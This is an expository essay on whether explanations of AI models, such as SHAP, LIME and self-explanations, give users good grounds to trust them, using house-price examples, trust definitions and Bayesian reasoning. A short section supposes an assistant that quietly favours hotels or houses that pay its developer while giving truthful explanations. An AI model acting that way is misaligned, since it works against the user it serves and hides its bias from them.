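# Whether explanations of AI systems give users good reason to trust them

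## What it means to explain a model and to trust it

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research into ways of showing people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. For example, the developers of a model that predicts house prices might add a display that lists the reasons for each prediction. For one house, the first line reads "near a large city: +$100,000". A prospective buyer who reads this knows that houses cost more near big cities, and so feels surer of the predicted price.

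There is a respectable argument for trusting a model more when its explanation makes sense to the buyer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people usually know something about the subject, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. A price without an explanation gives the buyer much less to check. But the buyer already knew that being near a big city affects prices, and learns only that the model matches this knowledge on one point. A model that put the effect at double its true size would match it too. How much the match should reassure the buyer depends on the kind of explanation and on what exactly the buyer now feels surer of.

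### Three kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. A small price formula is the standard case:

price = $150,000 + $2,000 × floor area in m² − $4,000 × distance to the city in km

For a house of 100 m² that stands 10 km from the city, the formula gives 150,000 + 200,000 − 40,000 = $310,000. The buyer can redo the sum and see that the same house would be priced $20,000 lower if it were 5 km further out. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed formulas like this one, with either two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, to people estimating New York apartment prices. However, Lipton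 (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

Most models in serious use are too complicated to understand by reading them, so people turn to post hoc explanations. A post hoc explanation is an account of the output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. The most common form is the feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the prediction. For a linear formula, anyone can work out each share by hand by multiplying the input's weight by the difference between its value for this house and its average value. Suppose the average house in the data has 90 m² and is 35 km out, so the formula prices it at $190,000.

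| Input | This house | Average house | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 m² | 90 m² | 2,000 × (100 − 90) = +$20,000 |
| Distance to the city | 10 km | 35 km | −4,000 × (10 − 35) = +$100,000 |

The shares add up to $120,000, which is the gap between this house's predicted price and the average one. The line that made the buyer nod comes from the bottom row, and it means only that nearness adds $100,000 compared with the average house in this data. If the comparison were with suburban houses that lie 12 km out on average, the same model would give nearness a share of $8,000 for the same house.

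In a complicated model, no input has a fixed weight, because its effect can depend on all the others. SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee proposed, handles this with an idea from game theory. It treats the inputs as players who together produce the gap between a given prediction and the average prediction. It then credits each input with the average change it makes when added to the others, over all the combinations it could join.

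Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses the example of an apartment with a predicted price of €300,000, where the average is €310,000. The nearby park contributes +€30,000, the 50 m² of floor area +€10,000, the second floor nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. These add up to −€10,000, the difference between the prediction and the average. To calculate the contribution of the cat ban, the method picks a combination of the other inputs, say the park and the floor area, and takes the missing floor number from another apartment chosen at random. It then runs the model once with the ban and once with the other apartment's cat rule, which allows cats. The two runs give €310,000 and €320,000, so the ban contributes −€10,000 this time. The method repeats this for all eight possible combinations of the other three inputs, using many randomly chosen apartments, and takes a weighted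 average.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up shares in this way, only one satisfies three conditions. The shares must sum to the model's output, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. These conditions tie the explanation to the model but not to apartments' sale prices, so a SHAP explanation can meet all three even when the model predicts prices very badly.

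LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, is more direct. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The formula describes the model only for cases close to that patient's, so each patient needs a new one. The two methods can give somewhat different shares for the same case, but Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, note that a user who does not know the mathematics will read them in much the same way.

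Language models can also explain their outputs in prose. A user can ask one to value the house and give its reasons, and get back a paragraph about the short commute, the size of the rooms and the demand for homes near the city. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call this self-explanation in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. The model generates the reasons as text, just as it generates the price, without a formula the user can recalculate or a separate method that probes the model from outside. As Lipton observes, people also explain their decisions in words without revealing how their brains reached them, and listeners often find the explanations useful anyway. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what the model did, and an explanation can sound sensible without being faithful.

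### Trust, reliance, reliability and trustworthiness

Trust here means a user's belief that a system will do a stated job, held while accepting the risk that it will not. This definition follows *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020), which adapted it from sociological work on trust between people. In the paper's example, a loan officer trusts computed credit scores by believing they are good enough to lend on, and by lending despite knowing that a wrong score may mean a default. Trust in this sense requires something to be at stake, so someone who looks up the price of a castle for fun may think well of the model but does not trust it.

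The stated job matters as much as the risk, because a person can trust a model to do one job and not another. Lipton describes models that forecast crime rates to help police decide where to send officers. A person may trust such a model to forecast accurately but not to make up for racial bias in its training data.

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever the user believes about it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. They note that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as an estate agent does when their firm insists on a model's valuations. Someone may also trust a system without relying on it. A seller may be willing to stake a sale on the model but never act on its price, because the bank accepts only a surveyor's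 valuation. Raees and Papangelis also describe a user who trusts a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do, for instance how far someone moves from a first estimate towards the model's. A buyer who guesses $250,000, sees the model's $310,000 and settles on $280,000 has moved half the way. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that studies that set out to examine the same thing can be hard to compare when they measure it in these different ways. Questionnaire answers may also fail to reflect what people will do.

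Reliability is how often a system is right on a stated task over a stated range of cases. A reliability figure given without that range can mislead badly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of posts from the same collection that were not used in training, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, where random guessing would give 50%. LIME showed that the classifier did poorly because it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the examples that contained "Posting" belonged to the atheism class.

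Trustworthiness is a system's ability to do the stated job. If the job is only to give correct answers, trustworthiness is the same as reliability, but the job can include more, such as treating two groups of loan applicants alike. Jacovi and Miller describe trust and trustworthiness as "entirely disentangled", meaning that people can trust a system that cannot do its job and fail to trust one that can. They call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

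### The claim that explanations build trust

Early logic-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s could already explain themselves by printing the steps of their inferences. Machine learning produced models that worked much better but that nobody could read, and in 2016 trust became a main reason for trying to read them. Ribeiro and colleagues opened their paper on LIME with the practical worry that people will not use a model they do not trust. That August DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals for a four-year programme to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The call cited LIME as a promising direction. Also in 2016, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which Afroogh and colleagues credit with making explanation a matter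 of legal compliance. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) reported that several authors considered trustworthiness the primary aim of an explainable model, and cautioned that a model's ability to induce trust may not be enough to make it explainable.

Lipton had already questioned what "trust" means in this context. If it is only confidence that a model will perform well, then good test results should be enough, and an explanation adds nothing. The religion classifier is a fair counterexample. Its test results were excellent, but anyone who relied on them would have been wrong about how it would perform on other data, so an explanation can add something. But this example supports only one version of the claim that explanations build trust, and the literature often conflates two.

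The evidence for the psychological claim that explanations make people trust AI systems more is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. Results differed between studies by far more than chance would produce, so the average may describe few real situations well. Visser (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, likewise calls the empirical findings mixed or inconclusive. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the systems that people came to trust were any good.

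On the other reading, explanations are meant to raise users' trust in a system when it is reliable and lower it when it is not. Jacovi and Miller state this aim explicitly and count distrust of a bad system as a success, alongside trust in a good one. DARPA's word "appropriately" suggests the same aim. Users can also trust a model in some cases and not others. Jacovi and Miller imagine a credit-scoring model that does no better than chance overall but is more often right about some groups of applicants than others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't improve the model, but it lets the loan officer trust it for those groups and ignore it for the rest.

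In the best-known experiment supporting this second reading, trust fell after people saw explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students said they trusted it to work in the real world. After they saw explanations that highlighted the parts of each picture behind the prediction, three did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, so most of them had evidently understood what was wrong. The explanations succeeded here, though with a small and expert group. But the experiment included no good classifier, so we cannot tell from it whether explanations would have raised these students'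 trust in a model that deserved it or only made them warier in general.

If the aim of the explanation is to raise trust, the house buyer's nod already shows that it worked. To judge whether it made the buyer's trust fit the model's reliability, someone must first compare the model's prices with what similar houses later sold for.

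## When trust is warranted and when it is justified

Suppose someone makes that comparison and finds the model's prices accurate. The buyer's trust then matches the model's accuracy, but perhaps only by luck, because the buyer might have accepted the same explanation from a much worse model. Two terms from the literature help distinguish lucky trust from sound trust. Trust is warranted when the system's actual ability to do the job causes it, and justified when the user has good reasons for it.

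Researchers often blur warranted and justified trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) collects conflicting definitions of "warranted trust". In one, it is a match between what a system can do and what its users think it can do, and in another, it is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. The same review quotes a definition of "justified trust" that comes down to whether users can predict the model's output. But users can be right about a system by accident, or wrong despite excellent reasons.

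### Trust in a stated job

The causal definition comes from Jacovi, Miller, Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg. In their account, trust in an AI system is always trust in a "contract", a stated job that the user expects the system to do. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's work on trust and commitment between people. For the house-price model, a contract might be "price houses in this county to within 10% of what they sell for".

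Jacovi and Miller quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and just as sure that it will crash on long ones full of images. Hoffman concludes that trust is not a single state. Jacovi and Miller answer that it can be, once the contract specifies what the system is trusted to do. The contract must also specify the circumstances, since a medical classifier may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on patients with unusual features. The task need not be the one the developers had in mind. A model that classifies patients poorly may still reveal correlations that give researchers leads on the causes of a disease, and they can trust it for that purpose.

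All this assumes that someone can tell whether the system kept the contract. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many decisions nobody can. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which way to go. The tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool did its stated job and deserved trust for that job, but this doesn't settle whether the hiker decided well. Benk and Sokol add that advice can change what a person wants, and so change the standard by which the person would judge the advice.

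Benk and Sokol accept that matching trust to trustworthiness is a useful aim for well-defined problems. Predicting a house's sale price is one such problem, because the prediction can be checked when the house sells. Deciding whether to buy the house is much less well defined, and a buyer whose trust in the predicted price is sound may still make a bad purchase.

### The causal test

Trust in a contract is warranted, on this account, if changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and good models tend to go together because a large budget pays for both, but the interface does not improve the predictions. If the developers damaged the model and left the interface alone, this user would trust it as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted.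 The paper cites a 2018 study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

The definition suggests an experiment in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Alter its real ability, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
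3. Measure their trust again.

If a model is made less accurate, the size of the resulting change in users' trust indicates how much of that trust was warranted. Suppose a researcher asks house buyers how likely a model's price estimate is to be within 10% of the sale price, and their average answer is 85%. The researcher then scrambles part of the model, so that the actual figure drops from 80% to 50%, lets the buyers use it on another batch of houses and asks again. If the average answer falls to 60%, their trust was responding to the model. If it stays at 85%, their trust depended on something else, perhaps the look of the page or explanations that seemed as sensible as before.

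If the buyers see no sale prices or other signs of the damage between the two measurements, even the most careful will answer 85% again. To test whether explanations can make trust warranted, the researcher should withhold every other clue and see whether buyers can tell from the explanations that the model has got worse. The wolf and husky experiment could not settle this, because it used the same bad classifier throughout.

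The people in the experiment must also have something to lose. Jacovi and Miller examined ERASER, a benchmark of seven language datasets for testing explanations, and found two or three tasks that took people real effort and could lead to a bad outcome if the AI was wrong. They argue that if a task is trivial and a wrong answer has no consequences, asking people whether they trust the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

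According to Benk and Sokol, researchers typically run the test by altering the system and measuring reliance. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) defends measuring reliance on the grounds that anyone can observe whether a person used the output, whereas matching trust to trustworthiness is a circular goal because philosophers still disagree about what trust in AI is. This is a fair practical point, but people can rely on a system they don't trust. The estate agent whose firm insists on the model's valuations will keep using them even after the model gets worse and the agent stops trusting it. An experimenter who only counted uses would wrongly conclude that the agent's trust had not changed.

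### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

Jacovi and Miller name two sources of warranted trust. One is the model's reasoning, which can give a user intrinsic trust. The user gains this trust only by understanding how the model really reached its output and finding that this fits their prior beliefs about good reasoning. Those beliefs can include what a model should ignore, such as the number of commas in a text. Jacovi and Miller compare intrinsic trust to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient need not understand the studies, but must know that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. Someone who doesn't know what good reasoning on a task looks like gains no intrinsic trust, however simple the model is.

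Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's real reasoning, so many explanations cannot produce it. If a language model writes a sensible paragraph about the short commute but arrived at its price some other way, the reader may well trust the model more, but that trust is not intrinsic.

A harder problem arises when both conditions hold. Suppose the buyer fully understands the price formula from the previous section and agrees that houses nearer the city should cost more. If the weight on distance doubles from $4,000 to $8,000 per km, the line in the explanation becomes "+$200,000", and the price of a 100 m² house 35 km out falls from $210,000 to $70,000. If the old weights were about right, the new prices are absurd. But a buyer who believes only that nearness raises prices will find the new formula just as reasonable.

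By Jacovi and Miller's own causal definition, then, this buyer's trust in the accuracy of the prices is unwarranted, even though it seems to meet their conditions for intrinsic trust. They treat a match with the user's beliefs as making a model more trustworthy, which is right only if those beliefs are true and specific enough to distinguish a good model from a bad one. The buyer's trust may still be warranted for a smaller contract, that the model will not treat nearness as a drawback, because the buyer would notice and object if it began to.

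Extrinsic trust comes from results. It is like trusting a doctor for a long record of correct diagnoses, or for a degree from a school with rigorous exams. Jacovi and Miller describe it as trust in the evaluation, and it requires both a good model and a good evaluation. They list three ways to get it:

- An expert can examine the model's reasoning or behaviour on behalf of people who cannot.
- People can watch how the model does in actual use. These are the most realistic cases, but nobody controls which ones turn up, and the right answers may never become known.
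- Developers can run the model on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Test sets represent real use imperfectly, but their makers can design them for a particular contract, for instance by checking that a model performs equally well for people of different races.

Evidence from data is reliable only if the test answers are correct, the cases are representative, conditions have not changed much since the test, and the score measures the contract itself. The last condition is hard to meet when the contract is "be fair", because there are several formal measures of fairness and no model can satisfy them all. The test of Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier did not use representative cases, so a high score on posts from one collection was weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on web pages from elsewhere.

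### Reasons for trust, and how closely to check

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, think that a causal link is not enough. They require the user to have a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and to check the system less because of that belief. They include checking, which they call monitoring, because of an old idea in philosophy that trusting someone means leaving them to get on with the work. They sort physicians who use a medical AI by these two requirements.

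| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has a justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy | Has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers | Finds it useful, but only under the supervision of a skilled physician |
| Has no such belief | Goes by colleagues' casual praise or an easy interface | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

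Only the physician at the top left has the kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi think explanations should produce. Under the wider definition used so far, the careful physician at the top right also trusts the AI, but only to be worth consulting.

Their main objection to the causal definition is that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and we can know that one causes the other without knowing how much trust is right. They give the example of a physician who stops checking a medical AI's outputs because an update lets users see summary statistics about its training data. The physician's trust is warranted because it responded to a real change in the system, which presumably made the system a little more transparent. But the trust is not justified, because seeing some statistics is a poor reason to stop checking diagnoses.

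A later account, Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, tries to say what the right degree would be. Suppose a company installs copies of its price model in many towns and sets a standard that each must meet, say 80% of prices within 10% of the sale price. Markets change, and after two years some copies no longer meet it. Let *r* be the objective probability that a given copy still does, and *c* a buyer's confidence that it does. The buyer's confidence is calibrated when *c* = *r*. If *r* is 0.7, the buyer should be 70% confident, and someone who is 95% confident trusts the copy too much. (Note that *r* is the chance that the copy meets the standard, which is different from the share of prices it gets right.)

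Whether the confidence is justified depends on how the buyer arrived at it. Ferrario calls a way of assessing systems reliable if a high proportion of the people who use it end up close to the truth, so that

|*c* − *r*| ≤ *ε*

for some small margin *ε*. With a margin of 0.1, reading the copy's maintenance record would count as reliable if most buyers who read such records came within ten percentage points of the true probability. A buyer's confidence is justified if and only if a reliable process of this kind caused it. This gives the word "calibrated" a precise meaning, but at the price of relying on a number that, as Ferrario concedes, is generally unknown. Researchers can only estimate it, for example from how often a system has been retrained or has seriously malfunctioned.

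Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations can do less for trust in AI than their advocates hope. Reading an explanation is a way of checking, so a physician who studies one for every diagnosis is trusting the AI less, in their sense of the word. They also argue that explanations don't show how reliable an algorithm is, since people can test that without them. They see more promise in using explanations to support trust in the physician and the AI as a pair. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion but hesitates, because the AI is on average more accurate than physicians of similar experience. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that mattered most to the prediction lie far from the lesion, so the dermatologist overrules the AI. The patient now has more reason to trust the pair, even though the AI is no better than before. Ferrario and Loi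 conclude that for the public to trust AI, at least some of its users must not trust it completely.

They present this as an argument from first principles, but it depends on physicians catching errors this way. It also doesn't fully account for what users learn over time. A buyer who spends months comparing a model's prices and explanations with actual sales, and finds the model sound, seems to have good reason to check less next year. Ferrario and Loi reply that the explanations can add to later trust only if they helped someone improve the model, and that other tests would then have to confirm the improvement. But the buyer can learn which prices to doubt even if nobody improves the model.

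Ferrario is more accommodating on this point in the 2025 paper, which describes Bob, a lung specialist who spends a lot of time studying an AI's specifications through a custom interface. Bob trusts the AI less for now, in the sense that he checks more, but what he learns may later justify checking less or not at all. Most of what he studies is information about accuracy and safety, so the example is only partly about explanations. Ferrario does propose a study of explanations themselves, in which physicians would use an AI with or without an explanation module over a long period so that researchers could see whether any early drop in trust is later made up. Bob's case also shows why the amount of checking is an imperfect measure of trust, since his hospital requires certain checks however confident he becomes.

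### Assistants that may serve someone else

A company that builds an AI assistant might have a stake in what its users buy. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) consider assistants that plan and act for a user over many steps, such as organising a party and paying for the venue. They argue that, to be justified in trusting such an assistant, a user needs evidence that it is competent, meaning that it can do what it is supposed to do, and aligned, meaning that it acts in line with the user's values and interests. They say the user also needs evidence that the developer is competent and aligned.

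The clearest example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a trusted friend who knows their tastes. It may be very good at booking, but by design it tends to choose flights and hotels from companies that have paid for privileged access. A similar assistant for house buyers could price every house accurately and give true reasons for each price, while showing only the houses that earned its developer a commission. Neither testing its prices nor explaining them would reveal the problem, because neither covers how it chooses which houses to show.

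Alignment can also fail by accident. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant trained on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their health. Its advice may sound compelling but be unsafe.

"Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?" recommends giving users evidence at three levels. The developer should test the assistant, including how people behave when they use it, and keep monitoring it after release. The company should publish what it has checked, in claims precise enough that others could prove them wrong, and have teams independent of the builders test the models. Auditors and regulators outside the company should check the company itself. All six authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which have an obvious interest in the matter, but they say that a company's own practices may not be enough, because its commercial goals can conflict with its users' interests.

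The paper also distinguishes two meanings of "justified". Trust can be justified because the user's evidence supports it, or because the system actually deserves it. According to the paper, the second is what ultimately matters, but users have only their evidence to go on, so the paper mostly uses the word in the first sense, as this account does. In this sense, good evidence makes it reasonable to trust the assistant, but someone who still declines to trust it is not making a mistake.

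### Four buyers

If a buyer trusts an excellent price model because its website looks professional, the trust is unwarranted, since the buyer would also have trusted a worse model with the same website. Jacovi and Miller point out that this trust will not be betrayed, because the model is good. The danger is that the buyer will later trust a bad model because its website looks professional too. The trust is probably also unjustified, although a buyer could argue that firms with money for designers usually have money for testing. That would be a weak reason for trust, and it would not make the trust warranted, because damaging this particular model would not change the buyer's trust.

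Another buyer pays close attention to how well models do, but always expects too much of them.

| Prices within 10% of the sale price | What the buyer expects |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |

This buyer passes the three-step test, because whenever the model gets 20 points worse, the buyer's trust falls by 20 points. But that trust is always ten points too high, and a researcher who looks only at changes will never find that out. This case illustrates Ferrario and Loi's objection. The trust is warranted but not calibrated, and a buyer who has seen the model's record has no good reason for the extra ten points. Treating "warranted" and "calibrated" as synonyms hides such cases. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a paper on questionnaires about trust in AI, defines warranted trust as trust calibrated with trustworthiness, and Jacovi and Miller themselves mention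 the two as equivalent.

A buyer can also have good evidence and still get a bad result. Suppose someone compares a model's prices with 200 recent local sales and finds 190 of them within 10%. The buyer then relies on the model and overpays by 25%. If the model is still right 95% of the time, this purchase was one of the 5% it gets wrong, and the buyer's trust was still warranted and justified. As Ferrario notes, people can assess a system correctly and still rely on it in a case where it errs. According to Jacovi and Miller, sociologists judge trust between people by its outcome, and call it justified if it was not betrayed. When the trusted party is an AI, Jacovi and Miller prefer to judge trust by its cause, because an AI's abilities are well defined and it has no intentions to consider.

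The case is harder if the market turned after those 200 sales and the model is now right only half the time. As long as the buyer had no sign of the change, the evidence still justified the trust, though not in Manzini and colleagues' stronger sense, because the model no longer deserved it. Whether the trust was warranted depends on when we imagine altering the model. If the model had been worse a year ago, it would have done badly on the 200 sales and the buyer would have trusted it less, but making it worse today would not affect the buyer's trust until new sales come in. Ferrario's account helps here because it attaches a time to both the system's trustworthiness and the user's confidence. Trust based on a test can lose its warrant as the test gets older, even if the buyer does nothing wrong.

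The last buyer knows nothing about the model but has asked a competent surveyor, who vouches for it. Jacovi and Miller count this as extrinsic trust by way of an expert. It can be warranted even if the buyer never sees a price or an explanation. If the surveyor tested the model and would have reported poor results, then a worse model would have led to a worse report and less trust. The buyer's trust is justified if the buyer has good reason to think the surveyor is competent and honest. Jacovi and Miller don't address that question because it concerns trust between people, and their causal definition covers only trust in AI.

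But the buyer in this case relies mostly on the surveyor, whose endorsement can be unreliable for several reasons. A surveyor paid by the model's developer might vouch for the model whatever the test results, and then the buyer's trust would no longer depend on how good the model is. The same would be true if the surveyor had run no tests and had only read a few of the model's explanations and found them sensible.

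## What a match with expectations shows about a model

A surveyor who has read a model's explanations but hasn't tested the model still has an argument for vouching for it. The explanations give the reasons a surveyor would give, so the model seems to price houses as a competent person would. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Interpretability* (2017), an industry guide, makes the same kind of argument about a formula that predicts loan repayment from a borrower's income and the size of the loan. If the weight on income is positive, a higher income always raises the predicted chance of repayment. *Interpretability* says this probably matches what experts expect, "which is reassuring to us and to regulators", and concludes that trust in the model is high.

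The guide is right that nothing can hide in so simple a formula. But knowing exactly what a formula does is different from knowing that borrowers behave as it predicts, and it takes several premises to get from one to the other. For the house-price model, the whole argument runs like this:

1. The explanation is faithful. Being near the city really does raise this model's prices.
2. The buyer's expectation is true. Houses near the city really do sell for more.
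3. Reliable models show this pattern much more often than unreliable ones.
4. The houses the model will price next resemble the ones whose explanations the buyer has seen.
5. So the model is probably reliable.

Here, "reliable" can mean that at least 80% of the model's prices fall within 10% of the sale price. People who make the argument usually say that the explanation is accurate and sensible, which is roughly what intrinsic trust requires. The main problem is that they rarely say how often bad models also have sensible explanations.

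### True explanations and true expectations

The price formula's explanation is certainly faithful, because "+$100,000" is part of the formula's arithmetic. Post hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation fits the doctor's understanding, even though the model doesn't. The doctor has learned nothing about the model. But the argument has other problems even when every explanation is faithful.

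The buyer's expectation must also be true, but people may accept an explanation that matches a false one. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), people judge a model's reasoning steps by how closely the steps fit prior knowledge, regardless of whether the model is correct. If a buyer wrongly believes that houses near schools sell for less, a model that makes the same mistake would reassure them.

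The city effect is a safer assumption, though it only roughly describes how location affects prices. In *Explaining drivers of housing prices with nonlinear hedonic regressions*, Wan, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used a linear formula and a neural network to predict sale prices around Baltimore from distance to the city centre and other features, such as house size. The network was more accurate, and the relationships it found were more complex and, in their view, more realistic. So two models can both use distance and still differ in accuracy.

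In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) examine scientists who reason in the opposite direction from the buyer. They start with an accurate model, explain it faithfully and conclude that the explanation describes how the world works. Oh and Jin argue that accuracy measures how well predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works the way the world does, so even perfect accuracy and faithfulness would not support the scientists' conclusion.

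The buyer has this problem too. A reliable model might not show the expected pattern, since it could price houses well from their postcodes without using distance at all, and an unreliable model might show it. How strongly a match suggests that a model is reliable depends on how often reliable and unreliable models show the pattern.

### How often bad models look sensible

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, put the rule for weighing such evidence in words:

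posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the model is reliable before the buyer sees the explanation, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing this explanation if the model is reliable, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is not.

As an illustration, suppose there are 200 price models, 100 reliable and 100 unreliable, so the buyer starts from even odds. Of these, 95 of the reliable models and 80 of the unreliable ones show the city effect. For comparison, developers also run every model on a held-out test, which uses past sales kept out of its training, and 95 of the reliable models and 10 of the unreliable ones pass.

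| What the buyer learns | Reliable models | Unreliable models | Probability that the model is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shows the city effect | 95 | 80 | 95 of 175 = 54% |
| It lacks the city effect | 5 | 20 | 5 of 25 = 20% |
| It passes the held-out test | 95 | 10 | 95 of 105 = 90% |
| It fails the held-out test | 5 | 90 | 5 of 95 = 5% |

Seeing the city effect raises the buyer's probability that the model is good from 50% to 54%. The Bayes factor is 95/80, or about 1.2, and Kass and Raftery, in their rough guidelines, describe anything between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention". Passing the test, by comparison, has a factor of 9.5. Not seeing the city effect is also fairly strong evidence, with a factor of 4 against the model. This asymmetry is unavoidable when most models show the expected pattern. Here 175 of 200 models would show it, so seeing it does little to separate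 the good ones from the bad.

Further matches with expectations may add little to the evidence from the city effect. The explanation may also show that larger houses cost more, a second bathroom adds value and a busy road lowers it. Ten such matches, each with a factor of 1.2, would raise the probability that the model is reliable from 50% to about 85% if they were independent. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a model trained on real sales will tend to pick up the obvious patterns together, whatever else is wrong with it. If the same 95 reliable and 80 unreliable models show all ten matches, the ten provide no more evidence than one.

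The buyer can also learn only so much from the direction of an effect. If developers chose the sign of the weight on distance by tossing a coin, they would get it right half the time. As long as unreliable models get the sign right at least that often, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 2, so a match cannot raise a 50% probability that the model is reliable above 67%.

My figure of 80 is invented, but researchers could measure the real one by explaining models they know to be bad. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends something similar for neural networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked activity in the salmon's brain to the emotions in the pictures because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

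The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, using random weights so that the network had learned nothing about language. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the network's activity still correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on that activity did better than expected from an untrained network. A standard statistical correction removes the correlations, but the paper says that in harder cases an effect can be well above chance and still no larger than in a randomised network. It therefore suggests applying the same explanation method to a randomised copy of the model and comparing the results.

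*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. Automatic scores of how interpretable those features are could be high even when the network's weights were random. The method may still learn more from a trained network than from a random one, but the overall scores may not show the difference.

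An unreliable price model is more likely to be a fairly accurate model with a serious flaw than a random network. Such a model is harder for the buyer to detect, because a model trained on real sales should show the city effect more often than a random network would.

However, *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) found that more accurate models had better explanations. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data, where they knew the true effect of every input. They concluded that high accuracy was necessary for explanations to recover the true effects reliably, but not sufficient, because models with almost the same accuracy could have very different explanations.

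If a model must be accurate for its explanations to get every effect right, in both direction and relative strength, then a full set of such explanations would be good evidence that the model is accurate. The buyer has weaker evidence, because they have only one line of explanation and can vouch only for the direction of the effect it describes.

### The same explanation for a right price and a wrong one

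Some errors do not show up in a feature attribution. Suppose the price formula from earlier is accurate, and another developer publishes the same formula but starts it at $240,000 instead of $150,000. Every price from the second model is then $90,000 too high. Both models price the 100 m² house 10 km from the city.

| | Accurate model | Model that is $90,000 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Its price for the average house | $190,000 | $280,000 |
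| Share for floor area | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |
| Share for distance to the city | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Its price for this house | $310,000 | $400,000 |
| Sale price | $310,000 | $310,000 |
| Error | $0 | $90,000 |

The buyer sees "near a large city: +$100,000" in both cases. The second model overprices this house by 29% and will miss the 10% standard for every house that sells for less than $900,000.

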